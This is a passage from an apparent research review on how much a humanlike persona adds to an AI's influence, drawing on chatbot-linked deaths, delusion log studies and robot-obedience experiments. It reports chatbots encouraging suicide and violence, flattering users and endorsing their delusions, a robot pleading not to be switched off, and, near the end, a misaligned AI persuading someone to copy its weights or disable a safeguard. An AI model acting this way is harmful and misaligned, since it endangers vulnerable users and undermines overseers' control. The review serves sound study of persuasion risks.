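| Belgian man | Romantic companion | The man, by his widow's account | Encouraged him |
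| Setzer | Fictional lover | Apparently Setzer | Discouraged suicide, then asked him to "come home" |
| Wongbandue | Flirtatious woman who claimed to be real | The chatbot | Proposed a meeting |
| Raine | General assistant | Raine | Referred him to help, but also encouraged and assisted him |
| Soelberg | General assistant he had named | Not known | Endorsed his delusions |

Deaths have followed conversations with general assistants as well as with chatbots playing fictional lovers, so a chatbot doesn't need to be designed as a companion to play a part in an extreme case. This fits the sceptics' view, but ChatGPT had humanlike qualities in these conversations too. Most of the alleged harm involves GPT-4o, the model whose warmth users campaigned to keep, and Soelberg had given it a name. ChatGPT also has far more users than any companion app, so we would expect it to appear in more cases even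 if each conversation with it were safer.

Sycophancy could explain much of what happened. In most of these cases, the user brought a plan or a belief and the chatbot supported it. A worried friend might have told Soelberg that his mother wasn't spying on him, or called his doctor. A chatbot that agrees with its users does neither, whether or not it has a name like Bobby.

Two of the cases fit this explanation badly. Wongbandue hadn't asked for an address. And if the Raine complaint is accurate, Adam wanted someone to find out about his plans, and ChatGPT argued against it instead of agreeing with him. In the alleged reply, ChatGPT also asked him to let their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. This appeals to a relationship, much like the request to keep a secret from one's sister, which seemed to suit Maya better than the text box.

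Sycophancy and human likeness tend to occur together, although a loving companion could still tell a user that he is wrong about his mother, and an impersonal chatbot could still praise his every idea. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector made their model both warmer and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that training language models to be warmer made them more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad.

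A trial could separate the effects of warmth and agreeableness by giving people one of four chatbots, either warm or neutral and either agreeable or candid, and measuring how each affected their belief in a harmless false claim. The lawsuits are unlikely to separate these effects, because a plaintiff who can show that a product was dangerous has little reason to work out which of two features made it so. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the state attorneys general cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion together as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users.

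### What the chat logs contain

Some users who came to harm have given researchers their full conversations, which are better evidence than the passages lawyers choose. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and it agreed with human judgments about 78% of the time on a sample.

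The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages by one figure in the paper, and in more than 80% by another. In 37.5% of their messages, they attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. But the researchers' definition of sycophancy is broad. It includes summarising what the user said, which good therapists also do, and claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does, which is as much a feature of a persona as of flattery.

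The chatbots also claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, though at least ten of the 19 people had mainly used GPT-4o, a general assistant. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in one of the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient.

This makes the two explanations harder to separate, because sycophancy can create a persona. A model that goes along with whatever its user says will behave like a lover towards someone who treats it as one, even if no designer gave it a name or a life story.

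Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot sent it. Romance may keep people talking, or people may express it when they already intend to talk for a long time. Romance and delusion didn't always occur together. Moore and colleagues noticed one group of users who had romantic relationships with their chatbots and another who treated them as friends or research partners while they "discovered" fantastic technologies.

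The chatbots responded unreliably in a crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in only 17% of cases and encouraged it in a third, although another passage in the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%.

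In one log, a user who believed that OpenAI had killed his AI girlfriend said he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her if he still wanted to. His motive for violence depended on the persona, because he wanted to avenge what he saw as a person. The chatbot made things worse by accepting the story and adding to it. In several other logs, fear that a "conscious" chatbot would be erased seemed to feed delusions about AI developers. A less disturbed form of the same sympathy might lead people to protect a misaligned AI.

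### How delusions build up

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 such users to estimate how delusional statements by the user and the chatbot affect what each of them writes next. Their model has four pathways of influence: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, and from each to its own later messages. It works as follows:

1. Each pathway has a running total, *z*, which goes up whenever the influencing party endorses a delusion.
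2. The total then shrinks by a fixed proportion with every turn taken by the party being influenced. The half-life is the number of turns it takes to lose half its value.
3. Multiplying *z* by a strength, β, gives the pathway's current push towards delusion.
4. Adding up the pushes on a user, plus a baseline for that person, gives the log-odds that the user's next message will endorse a delusion. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are their logarithm.) The same sum, with the other two pathways, predicts the chatbot's next message.

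If new delusional messages arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded, the pushes accumulate.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but the effect disappeared almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer, and on average it multiplied the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5. The largest average effect came from the chatbot's own earlier messages, which roughly tripled the odds of a delusional reply (a log-odds increase of 1.09). This effect was large partly because chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared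 with 15.3% of users' messages.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements did more to keep delusions going than sycophancy, the usual explanation. For example, a chatbot that has told someone he is a prophet tends to keep treating him as one. Sycophancy also played a part. In their model, this means that the chatbot echoes the user and the user takes encouragement from the echo.

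This consistency could come from a stable persona, but a plain chatbot could be just as consistent, because language models generally continue a conversation in the way it has been going. The study's model cannot separate these explanations because it records only whether each message endorsed a delusion, not warmth, names or claimed feelings. The result therefore weakens the case for sycophancy as a complete explanation without strengthening the case for personas.

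The analysis also does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. The model fit the logs much worse without the pathway from chatbot to user, so the chatbots' messages help predict what users wrote next. But something else could have influenced both the chatbots' messages and the users'. For example, someone who has stopped sleeping might write increasingly strange messages and also ask questions that draw out strange replies. An experiment could settle this, but it would mean deliberately making people delusional.

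### How common such conversations are

These cases show that people can come to serious harm after a chatbot encourages them, but not how often this happens. The cases come from lawsuits and from logs donated to a study of harm, which leave out people whose conversations went well.

Company figures give some idea of how many people are at risk. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that month that, in a given week, 0.15% of users (about 1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% (about 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its assistant Claude are for purposes such as emotional support, advice and companionship.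 That figure mostly counts ordinary conversations, so it is little help in estimating how common crises are.

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, around 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on them, and many would have mentioned their troubles to it. We therefore can't tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the total. We also can't use them to rule out a large effect, because even a 1% increase would mean about 700 more deaths a year, which would be very hard to notice among so many.

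Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. In 2024, Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are self-reports from people who chose to keep using the app, so they are no better evidence of a typical effect than the lawsuits. But if a persona adds influence, some of that influence may be good, as it apparently was when Chail remembered what Sarai had told him.

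Working out what the persona added would require comparing the people in these cases with similar people who used a plainer chatbot. Only AI companies have enough conversations to do this. They regularly change how warm their models are, so they could check whether signs of crisis became more or less common after each change. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm and near misses with independent researchers, who could then look for the same pattern.

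## Overtrust and obedience toward robots

Lawsuits can't easily separate a chatbot's persona from its readiness to agree, but experiments with robots can isolate some of the other things that might make people obey a machine. Most of the robots in these experiments had almost none of the fluency that sceptics think gives an AI its influence. They spoke a few scripted lines or had a hidden human operator, and some looked nothing like a person. People often did what the robots asked anyway, which is hard to explain if influence depends on either fluency or a humanlike persona.

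### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment is reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led 26 people to a conference room, performing badly for half of them, and the researchers then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), on a bad run the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the conference room. While participants filled in a survey with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

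All 26 people followed the robot. With only 13 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that the bad run made a difference. The true rate of following after a bad run could be as low as about 75%, though that would still be high for a robot that had just got lost.

The researchers then tried other failures on a few more people. Computerworld reports that five people who had seen the robot break down still followed it. In another test, the robot directed people to a dark room blocked by furniture. Two obeyed, and two stood beside the robot instead of leaving by a fire exit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found only one way to stop people from following the robot, which was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

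This robot was barely humanlike. It was a brightly coloured machine with red lights, white "arms" for pointing, and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The researchers suspect that it became an authority figure under time pressure. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several participants said the lit-up sign had made the robot seem more legitimate. The sign identified the robot as an emergency guide, which people would want in a fire.

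Other explanations would make the experiment weaker evidence of overtrust. Participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the study. The experiment also didn't test a lit arrow in place of the robot, so we don't know how many people would have followed one.

Robots have been much less successful in other evacuations. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual experiment in which people sometimes saw a crowd running the other way. A robot led them all the way to an exit in one version and pointed them towards the next robot in the other.

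| What people had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

A crowd reduced the robot's influence more than an earlier mistake did. Wagner, who also worked on the smoke experiment, warns that people may not react to a simulated emergency as they would to a real one. But he cites a study by another team in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. Everyone in the smoke experiment followed the robot, probably largely because they had nobody else to follow.

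Information also increased compliance, as the sceptics would expect. In another simulated emergency, described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained its directions.

Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, and not childish or overly commercial. He also recommends that they keep conversations short. By these criteria, Maya would be poorly suited to guiding an evacuation.

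### Odd requests from a faulty host

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to lunch at a supposed friend's house. The friend was out, so the friend's robot received them. For some participants the robot worked properly, while for others it misunderstood their choices and drove in the wrong direction. The robot then made four unusual requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them.

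People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Across both versions of the robot, 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. Their willingness depended more on what the robot asked for than on how well it worked, and it seemed to depend especially on whether the action could be undone.

In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues sorted people's explanations for what they had done. Some people gave more than one kind:

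- 65% described something like an autopilot mode, in which they just followed instructions.
- 20% mentioned that they were in an experiment or said that they wouldn't normally act this way. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so the true share may be higher.
- 15% expressed regret.

Some participants also saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer, so they may have been partly obeying a person they assumed had approved its requests. One participant trusted that somebody had programmed the robot to do the right thing. If a hospital or bank chose an AI system with a hidden aim, people could trust it for the same reason.

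### A robot with cookies

Booth and colleagues tested a robot on passers-by who didn't know they were in an experiment and so couldn't have been trying to please the experimenter. They placed the robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot with no face or limbs, outside two Harvard dormitories that only people with a swipe card could enter. A hidden operator had it say hello and ask people to let it in. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves getting in that way.

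In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

| Who met the robot | Let in the plain robot | Let in the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| A group | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

For people on their own, the disguise made a difference of 57 percentage points. The samples are small, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 points, but even 30 is large. The robot's body and synthetic voice stayed the same, but the disguise gave it an obvious reason to be there. People who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody who met the delivery robot gave this as a reason for their decision.

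People's decisions to let the robot in did not detectably depend on whether they thought it was acting by itself or under remote control. This is some evidence against the idea that they helped because they sensed a human behind it, although they talked to it more when they thought a person was in control.

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those trials they helped it anyway. But many people may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about their concerns afterwards, which makes the result less alarming. Others helped for reasons that would soon stop mattering, as when one student let the robot in just so she could share the video on Snapchat.

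A human would probably have done at least as well as the robot. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents who followed employees got into restricted areas of airports in 71 of 75 attempts. But the delivery disguise raises concerns about misuse because it required little more than a logo and some cookies. The software equivalent is an AI agent that introduces itself as the IT department's password assistant.

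### A robot as the boss

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter pressed people to keep giving what they thought were electric shocks to a stranger. Researchers at the University of Manitoba ran a much milder version with a robot in charge, and two of them describe it in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants renamed computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter gave increasingly firm prompts, ending by saying that the experiment required them to continue.

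The experimenter was a 27-year-old male actor in a lab coat for half the participants and Nao, a 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robot with a childlike voice, for the rest. With the human, 86% of people kept working for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with Nao. People argued with Nao and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had carried on working even though they thought it might be broken.

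Further experiments suggest that this result isn't due to Nao being more humanlike than a TurtleBot. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared robots with different bodies, as well as one that people knew was under remote control. About half of participants obeyed a robot, and neither its body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect. The researchers think its perceived authority may matter more. In a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, they add that people may shift the authority from the robot to a person. Someone who obeys Nao may therefore be obeying the university.

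Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested appearance more directly. They had 60 people practise finding military vehicles in blurry radar images, with a coach called Alex. Participants could move on to a test whenever they felt ready, but the first four times they tried, Alex urged them to keep practising. Alex was a human, a Nao or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner) with a camera on top. The robots shared a synthetic voice, and all three coaches used the same script.

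| Coach | How human it looks (0–100) | Extra practice after first trying to stop | Extra images examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 21.5 minutes | 86 |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 minutes | 28 |
| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 9.8 minutes | 32 |

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, kept people practising about as long as Nao, a humanoid robot. Each coach had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Nao might keep people practising up to four minutes longer than the Roomba, or almost five minutes less. But the gap between either robot and the human coach was about 12 minutes, and the coach's appearance can't explain most of it unless appearance only starts to matter when a coach looks more human than Nao.

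Fluency can't explain the gap either, because the human coach said the same lines as the robots and ignored any question that wasn't in the script. She was a real person and one of the researchers, so participants may have cared what she thought of them. If that explains the gap, an AI would get the same benefit only if people mistook it for a human, so Maya would not.

A repeat of the study tested 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who are used to following orders, and added a large humanoid robot called Baxter. The results were similar. People complied with robots for up to 11 minutes, less than with a human, and human-likeness had only a weak effect.

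These experiments varied the robot's body much more than its personality. Haring and colleagues suggest that the Nao and the Roomba did equally well because they behaved identically, and cite other work in which humanlike behaviour mattered more than humanlike appearance. Maya's persona is almost entirely behaviour, so the results are good evidence that giving her a face would add little to her influence, but weaker evidence that her warmth adds little.

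Robots can also be less persuasive when they have authority. Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* describes an experiment in which the researcher Shane Saunderson had a humanoid robot called Pepper offer suggestions to people working on tasks. He introduced Pepper as the participant's peer in half the tasks and put it in charge in the rest. Saunderson and his co-author Goldie Nejat concluded in 2021 that robots are more persuasive as peers and should avoid authority. Perhaps people accept orders from a machine when an institution has given it a job that makes the orders sensible, as with a fire guide, but resent one that bosses them around while they solve a puzzle. On this account, an equal such as Maya would be more persuasive when people are free to ignore the advice.

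### Being in the room

A robot can also influence people by being physically present. Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, had people move books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request to throw books in the bin, and they gave it more personal space.

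The robot was equally humanlike in both versions, so its appearance can't explain the difference. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 33 experiments. Robots were more persuasive, and people saw them more positively, when the robots were in the room rather than on a screen. People responded no differently to a real robot shown on a screen than to an animated character. Li counted how many results went in each direction rather than pooling their sizes, so the survey doesn't measure how big the advantage is.

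The effect of a coach's physical presence may be fairly small. In Haring and colleagues' first study, people practised for 15.6 extra minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 with one on video. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but just reached it after the researchers adjusted for how long people had practised before trying to stop.

Maya runs on a phone, so she doesn't have the advantage of physical presence. She would probably become somewhat more influential if her developer put her in a robot, but so would the text box, even in a robot that didn't look human. Physical presence therefore adds to an AI's influence without adding much to the difference a persona makes.

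### Where human-likeness does seem to help

Some robot research suggests that humanlike personas do increase trust and compliance. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which people trusted a self-driving car to perform more competently when it had more humanlike features, including a name and a voice. Haring and colleagues cite a study in which people followed a robot's suggestions more when it used gaze and gestures as well as speech. In another study they cite, people complied more with a robot whose manner matched the seriousness of the task, so a playful persona may increase compliance during a game but reduce it during a fire.

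In a 2021 meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found that humanlike robot design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, though not on every kind of outcome. As with the chatbot meta-analyses, an average that includes how much people like a robot is only weak evidence of whether they obey it. Hancock and colleagues found in a 2011 meta-analysis that trust in robots depended mostly on how well they performed. That is compatible with the cases described above, in which people lost trust in faulty robots but still cooperated with them.

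Rapport is harder to assess. In 2018, Aroyo and colleagues modelled an experiment on the methods of con artists, who gather information, build trust and then exploit it. A child-sized humanoid robot called iCub helped people in a treasure hunt. It asked them personal questions, offered hints and later suggested that they gamble their winnings. People tended to disclose sensitive information, follow the hints and take the gamble. People worry about the same sequence with Maya, and here it took a single session. But every participant met the same friendly humanoid, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a plain machine with equally useful hints would have influenced people less. Many people might also have gambled a small prize without encouragement.

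The strongest robot evidence that personas add influence comes from a study in which a Nao robot objected to being switched off. After participants had worked with the robot on some tasks, the researchers asked them to switch it off. It begged 43 of them not to, saying that it was afraid of the dark. According to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, 13 of the 43 left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected. BGR reports that some who left it on told the researchers they felt sorry for it, while others said it didn't want them to switch it off.

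Nao's claim to have feelings explains this result. Its role and physical presence do not, because a silent Nao had both. Friendliness beforehand seems to have mattered less. Some people had chatted sociably with Nao and others had only done tasks with it, and those who hesitated longest were the ones whose Nao had been businesslike until it begged. The researchers suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression these people had formed. If so, a machine's appeal to sympathy may work without a long relationship, or even much warmth, beforehand.

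Leaving a toy-sized robot switched on does no harm, yet 30 of the 43 people switched it off. Aike Horstmann, who led the study, cautioned against concluding that machines can easily manipulate everyone's emotions. An engineer with a good reason to shut down a dangerous system would presumably be harder to persuade. Still, almost a third of an ordinary group left the robot on after it objected in a few scripted sentences.

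### Robots that can answer back

Language models may make some of these results outdated. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that researchers can use scripted and remote-controlled robots to study how people respond to a fixed attempt at persuasion, but not how a machine chooses its own approach. When participants in Manitoba proposed a compromise, Nao could only give the next prompt. A robot running on a language model could accept the compromise, ask for ten more minutes and explain what the data was for.

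Such a robot would have an assigned role, a physical presence and the fluency that earlier robots lacked, so people would probably comply with it more than they did with those robots, even if it looked nothing like a person. It could also beg more convincingly than Nao. To measure how much a persona adds, researchers could repeat the switch-off experiment and compare a robot that says it is afraid with one that gives a practical reason to leave it on, such as an unfinished backup.

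## Which kinds of influence need a persona

People let a faceless robot into locked dormitories because it had a logo and a box of cookies. Some people left another robot, Nao, switched on because it said it was afraid. Only Nao needed a persona to influence people, so how much Maya's persona adds to her influence depends on which kinds of influence she uses.

Psychologists usually sort kinds of influence by how they affect the person being influenced. Cialdini's principles, for example, are reciprocity, commitment, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity and unity, and Vonschallen and colleagues use them as one of their starting points. The table below instead sorts channels of influence by what an AI needs in order to use them.

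| Channel | Can a plain assistant use it? | What a persona adds | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and argument | Yes | Nothing to the argument itself | Strong, from Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments |
| Perceived expertise | Yes | Little, and clumsy warmth may do harm | Moderate, from Yazan and colleagues' neutral assistant |
| Assigned authority | Yes, once an institution gives it a role | A job title at most | Moderate, from small experiments such as Booth and colleagues' delivery robot |
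| Agreement and flattery | Yes | Little | Moderate, from an experiment that varied flattery and tone separately |
| Liking and rapport | Partly | A stronger bond | Good for the bond, from Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, but poor for what people do because of it |
| Reciprocity and commitment | Commitment yes, reciprocity perhaps | Someone to owe a favour to | Poor, since the petition experiments didn't vary the persona |
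| Fear of losing the relationship | Barely | Nearly everything | Poor, and the pleading farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments did badly |
| Sympathy for a being thought to suffer | Not without claiming feelings | Nearly everything | Moderate for small favours, from the Nao that begged, but poor for large ones |
| Posing as a particular human | Not while it admits to being an AI | Help with a false identity | Good for passing as some human, but poor for passing as a particular one |

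There is better evidence for the channels of influence that a plain assistant can use than for those that need a persona. This may be because the persona channels are weak, but researchers have also studied them much less.

The table leaves out some techniques that clearly need no persona. El-Sayed and colleagues list changes to how an AI presents a choice, such as setting a default, cherry-picking facts or adding a poor option to make another look better. A text box that listed the fund beside two obviously worse ones could steer people towards it without recommending anything.

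### Expertise, authority and flattery

A plain assistant can seem expert just by answering well. In the flood-barrier experiment, people trusted the assistant's competence most when it had no warmth or tailoring, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wanted the right answer found cold but competent sources more persuasive than warm but incompetent ones. People deciding where to put their savings presumably want the right answer too.

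Authority is harder to classify, because El-Sayed and colleagues count a work role such as "tutor" among the cues that make a chatbot seem human, which would make a job title a small part of a persona. But the robot experiments suggested that the authority comes mostly from whoever gave the system the job, so giving a hospital's text box Maya's personality wouldn't make it more official.

Flattery doesn't seem to need a persona, though it may look like the most doubtful entry because we usually associate it with people who want us to like them. The best evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. Then they asked 804 people to imagine being in one of four disputes, such as a family quarrel, in which most outsiders thought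 the person was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't, written either in a machine-like style or in the tone of a close friend.

Replies that took people's side raised their ratings of how much they were in the right by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, and made them less willing to apologise or make amends. A friendly tone didn't change these judgments, but it made people trust the model's moral character more, mainly when the reply disagreed with them. So a persona may be more useful for delivering criticism than praise.

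In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a critical model. Those who talked to the flattering model again felt more in the right, this time by about 1 point. The researchers had told the critical model to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so its harshness may explain part of the gap.

Flattery might even work better from a plain assistant than from one with a persona. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering model as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one. If a persona like Maya tells you that you were right to fall out with your sister, you might think she is just on your side, whereas the same verdict from a plain assistant could seem more impartial.

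### Rapport, favours and the fear of loss

Liking needs a persona only to a degree, because people can warm to a polite assistant that has no name. But small talk may add to an assistant's influence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to change people's views about eating habits while a second AI agent was either persuaded or not. When the second agent was persuaded, people who had started with an icebreaker conversation changed their own views more than people who had not. When it wasn't persuaded, those who'd had the icebreaker changed their views less than people who had seen no second agent. Most experiments on humanlike cues found smaller effects, so I would want a replication before relying much on this result.

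Through a text box, an AI can build up from small commitments to larger ones, as it did in some of the petition experiments. After the Save the Children experiment, people rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the professional canvassers on this technique. But they rated it higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, even though its instructions were to explain what donations achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

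It is less clear whether reciprocity needs a persona. You might feel no obligation to the text box after it sorts out your taxes for free, whereas Maya is at least someone to be grateful to. But the psychologist B. J. Fogg argued that computers can use reciprocity to influence people whenever they give social cues, and fluent conversation may be enough of a cue.

Fear of losing a relationship requires a persona, because the user must see the AI as someone they could lose. People also dread losing useful tools, and a company can exploit that by raising the price, but this works just as well with a spreadsheet. The distinction between losing a relationship and losing a tool is not always clear. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version. Some of them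 had apparently hoped for a kinder farewell, even though that version was designed to avoid relationships.

When people say goodbye to a companion instead of just closing the app, they also give it a chance to plead with them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chatbot data, and in more than half of some of the longest ones, so the most engaged users give a companion the most chances. That doesn't mean the plea will work, and pleas between strangers mostly annoyed people.

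An appeal to sympathy needs a persona partly by definition, because a text box that said deletion would hurt would be claiming an inner life, which is part of a persona. A long relationship may also create the belief that such an appeal depends on. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had used the warm versions for a month rated AI 11 points higher for how conscious it seemed than people who had used the cold ones. They also became more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, an effect that was not detected after a single session.

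### Posing as a human

An AI that poses as your brother and asks for money relies on the trust your brother has earned, whereas Maya has to earn your trust herself. Unlike Maya's influence, the impostor's also depends on a false belief about who is writing, and it should mostly disappear once you call your brother.

A persona helps an AI pass as human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted with a human and a machine at once and tried to tell which was which. Two models passed when instructed to play a humanlike character. Without those instructions, they passed with one group of participants but not with another.

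Imitating a particular person is harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. When participants chatted with the author and the system together, they mistook the system for the author in 7 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, so participants may have been guessing or fairly good at spotting the imitation. The paper also cites a test in which imitations fooled strangers much more easily than acquaintances, which is somewhat reassuring because a scammer posing as someone's brother has to fool a person who knows him.

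### When people keep coming back

A rough formula shows how much it could matter if a persona brings people back more often:

total influence = people reached × conversations per person × effect per conversation × share that lasts

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses a simpler division, between exposing people to a message and getting them to accept it. The longer formula has separate terms for the number of people and the number of conversations because a persona might raise one and lower the other.

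Suppose a million people each ask the text box about money ten times a year. Each conversation makes them 2 points more willing to buy the fund, on a scale from 0 to 100, and 10% of that shift lasts. The lasting shift over a year totals 1,000,000 × 10 × 2 × 0.1, which is 2 million points, or 2 points per person. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Version | People | Conversations each | Effect of each | Share that lasts | Total |
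|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 points | 10% | 2 million points |
| Maya, if people return twice as often | 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 points | 10% | 4 million points |
| Maya, if people would have used the text box just as much | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 points | 10% | 2 million points |
| Maya, if half the users leave and the rest return twice as often | 500,000 | 20 | 2 points | 10% | 2 million points |

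In each of these cases, an experiment that compared one conversation with Maya to one with the text box would correctly find no difference. But Maya would double the total influence if she led people to return twice as often, and add nothing if they would have used the assistant as much without her, which is quite likely for people who already consult one all day at work.

Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point that, for digital content, the amount of exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. But the size of Maya's advantage here is unknown. Kirk and colleagues' trial couldn't measure it, because everyone was supposed to talk to the AI every weekday, though people who had used a warm version said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. But flattery may have a similar effect. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated their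 likelihood of using the flattering model again 13% higher, so a text box that agrees with everyone could get some of the same return visits.

The formula also assumes that the twentieth conversation moves people as much as the first. It might move them less, because Maya has used up her best arguments or because people have noticed how often the fund comes up. If each conversation had 80% of the effect of the one before, ten conversations would shift people by 8.9 points before any fading, and twenty would shift them by 9.9, only 11% more. Later conversations could also work better than early ones if trust grows. Carrillo and colleagues note that most studies measure a single exposure, and that repeated conversations probably affect people to varying degrees.

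A persona might also change what share of the influence lasts. According to a standard theory of persuasion described by Vonschallen and colleagues, attitudes last longer when people have thought carefully about the arguments than when they have responded to something superficial, such as an attractive speaker. Any extra influence Maya gets from being likeable could therefore fade sooner, although further conversations with her could renew it. So far, the theory has not predicted AI's effects especially well. Hackenburg and colleagues thought that long, rapid messages might leave people little time to think and so produce short-lived effects, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

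### Mass influence and a few committed helpers

The formula treats a shift of 0.1 points in each of a million people as equal to a shift of 100 points in each of a thousand, since both total 100,000 points. Small shifts in many people can be very valuable to someone selling a fund or trying to win a close election. But a misaligned AI that wants somebody to copy its weights or switch off a safeguard needs one person who has the access and will do it, and it gains almost nothing from making a million people each 0.1 points more willing.

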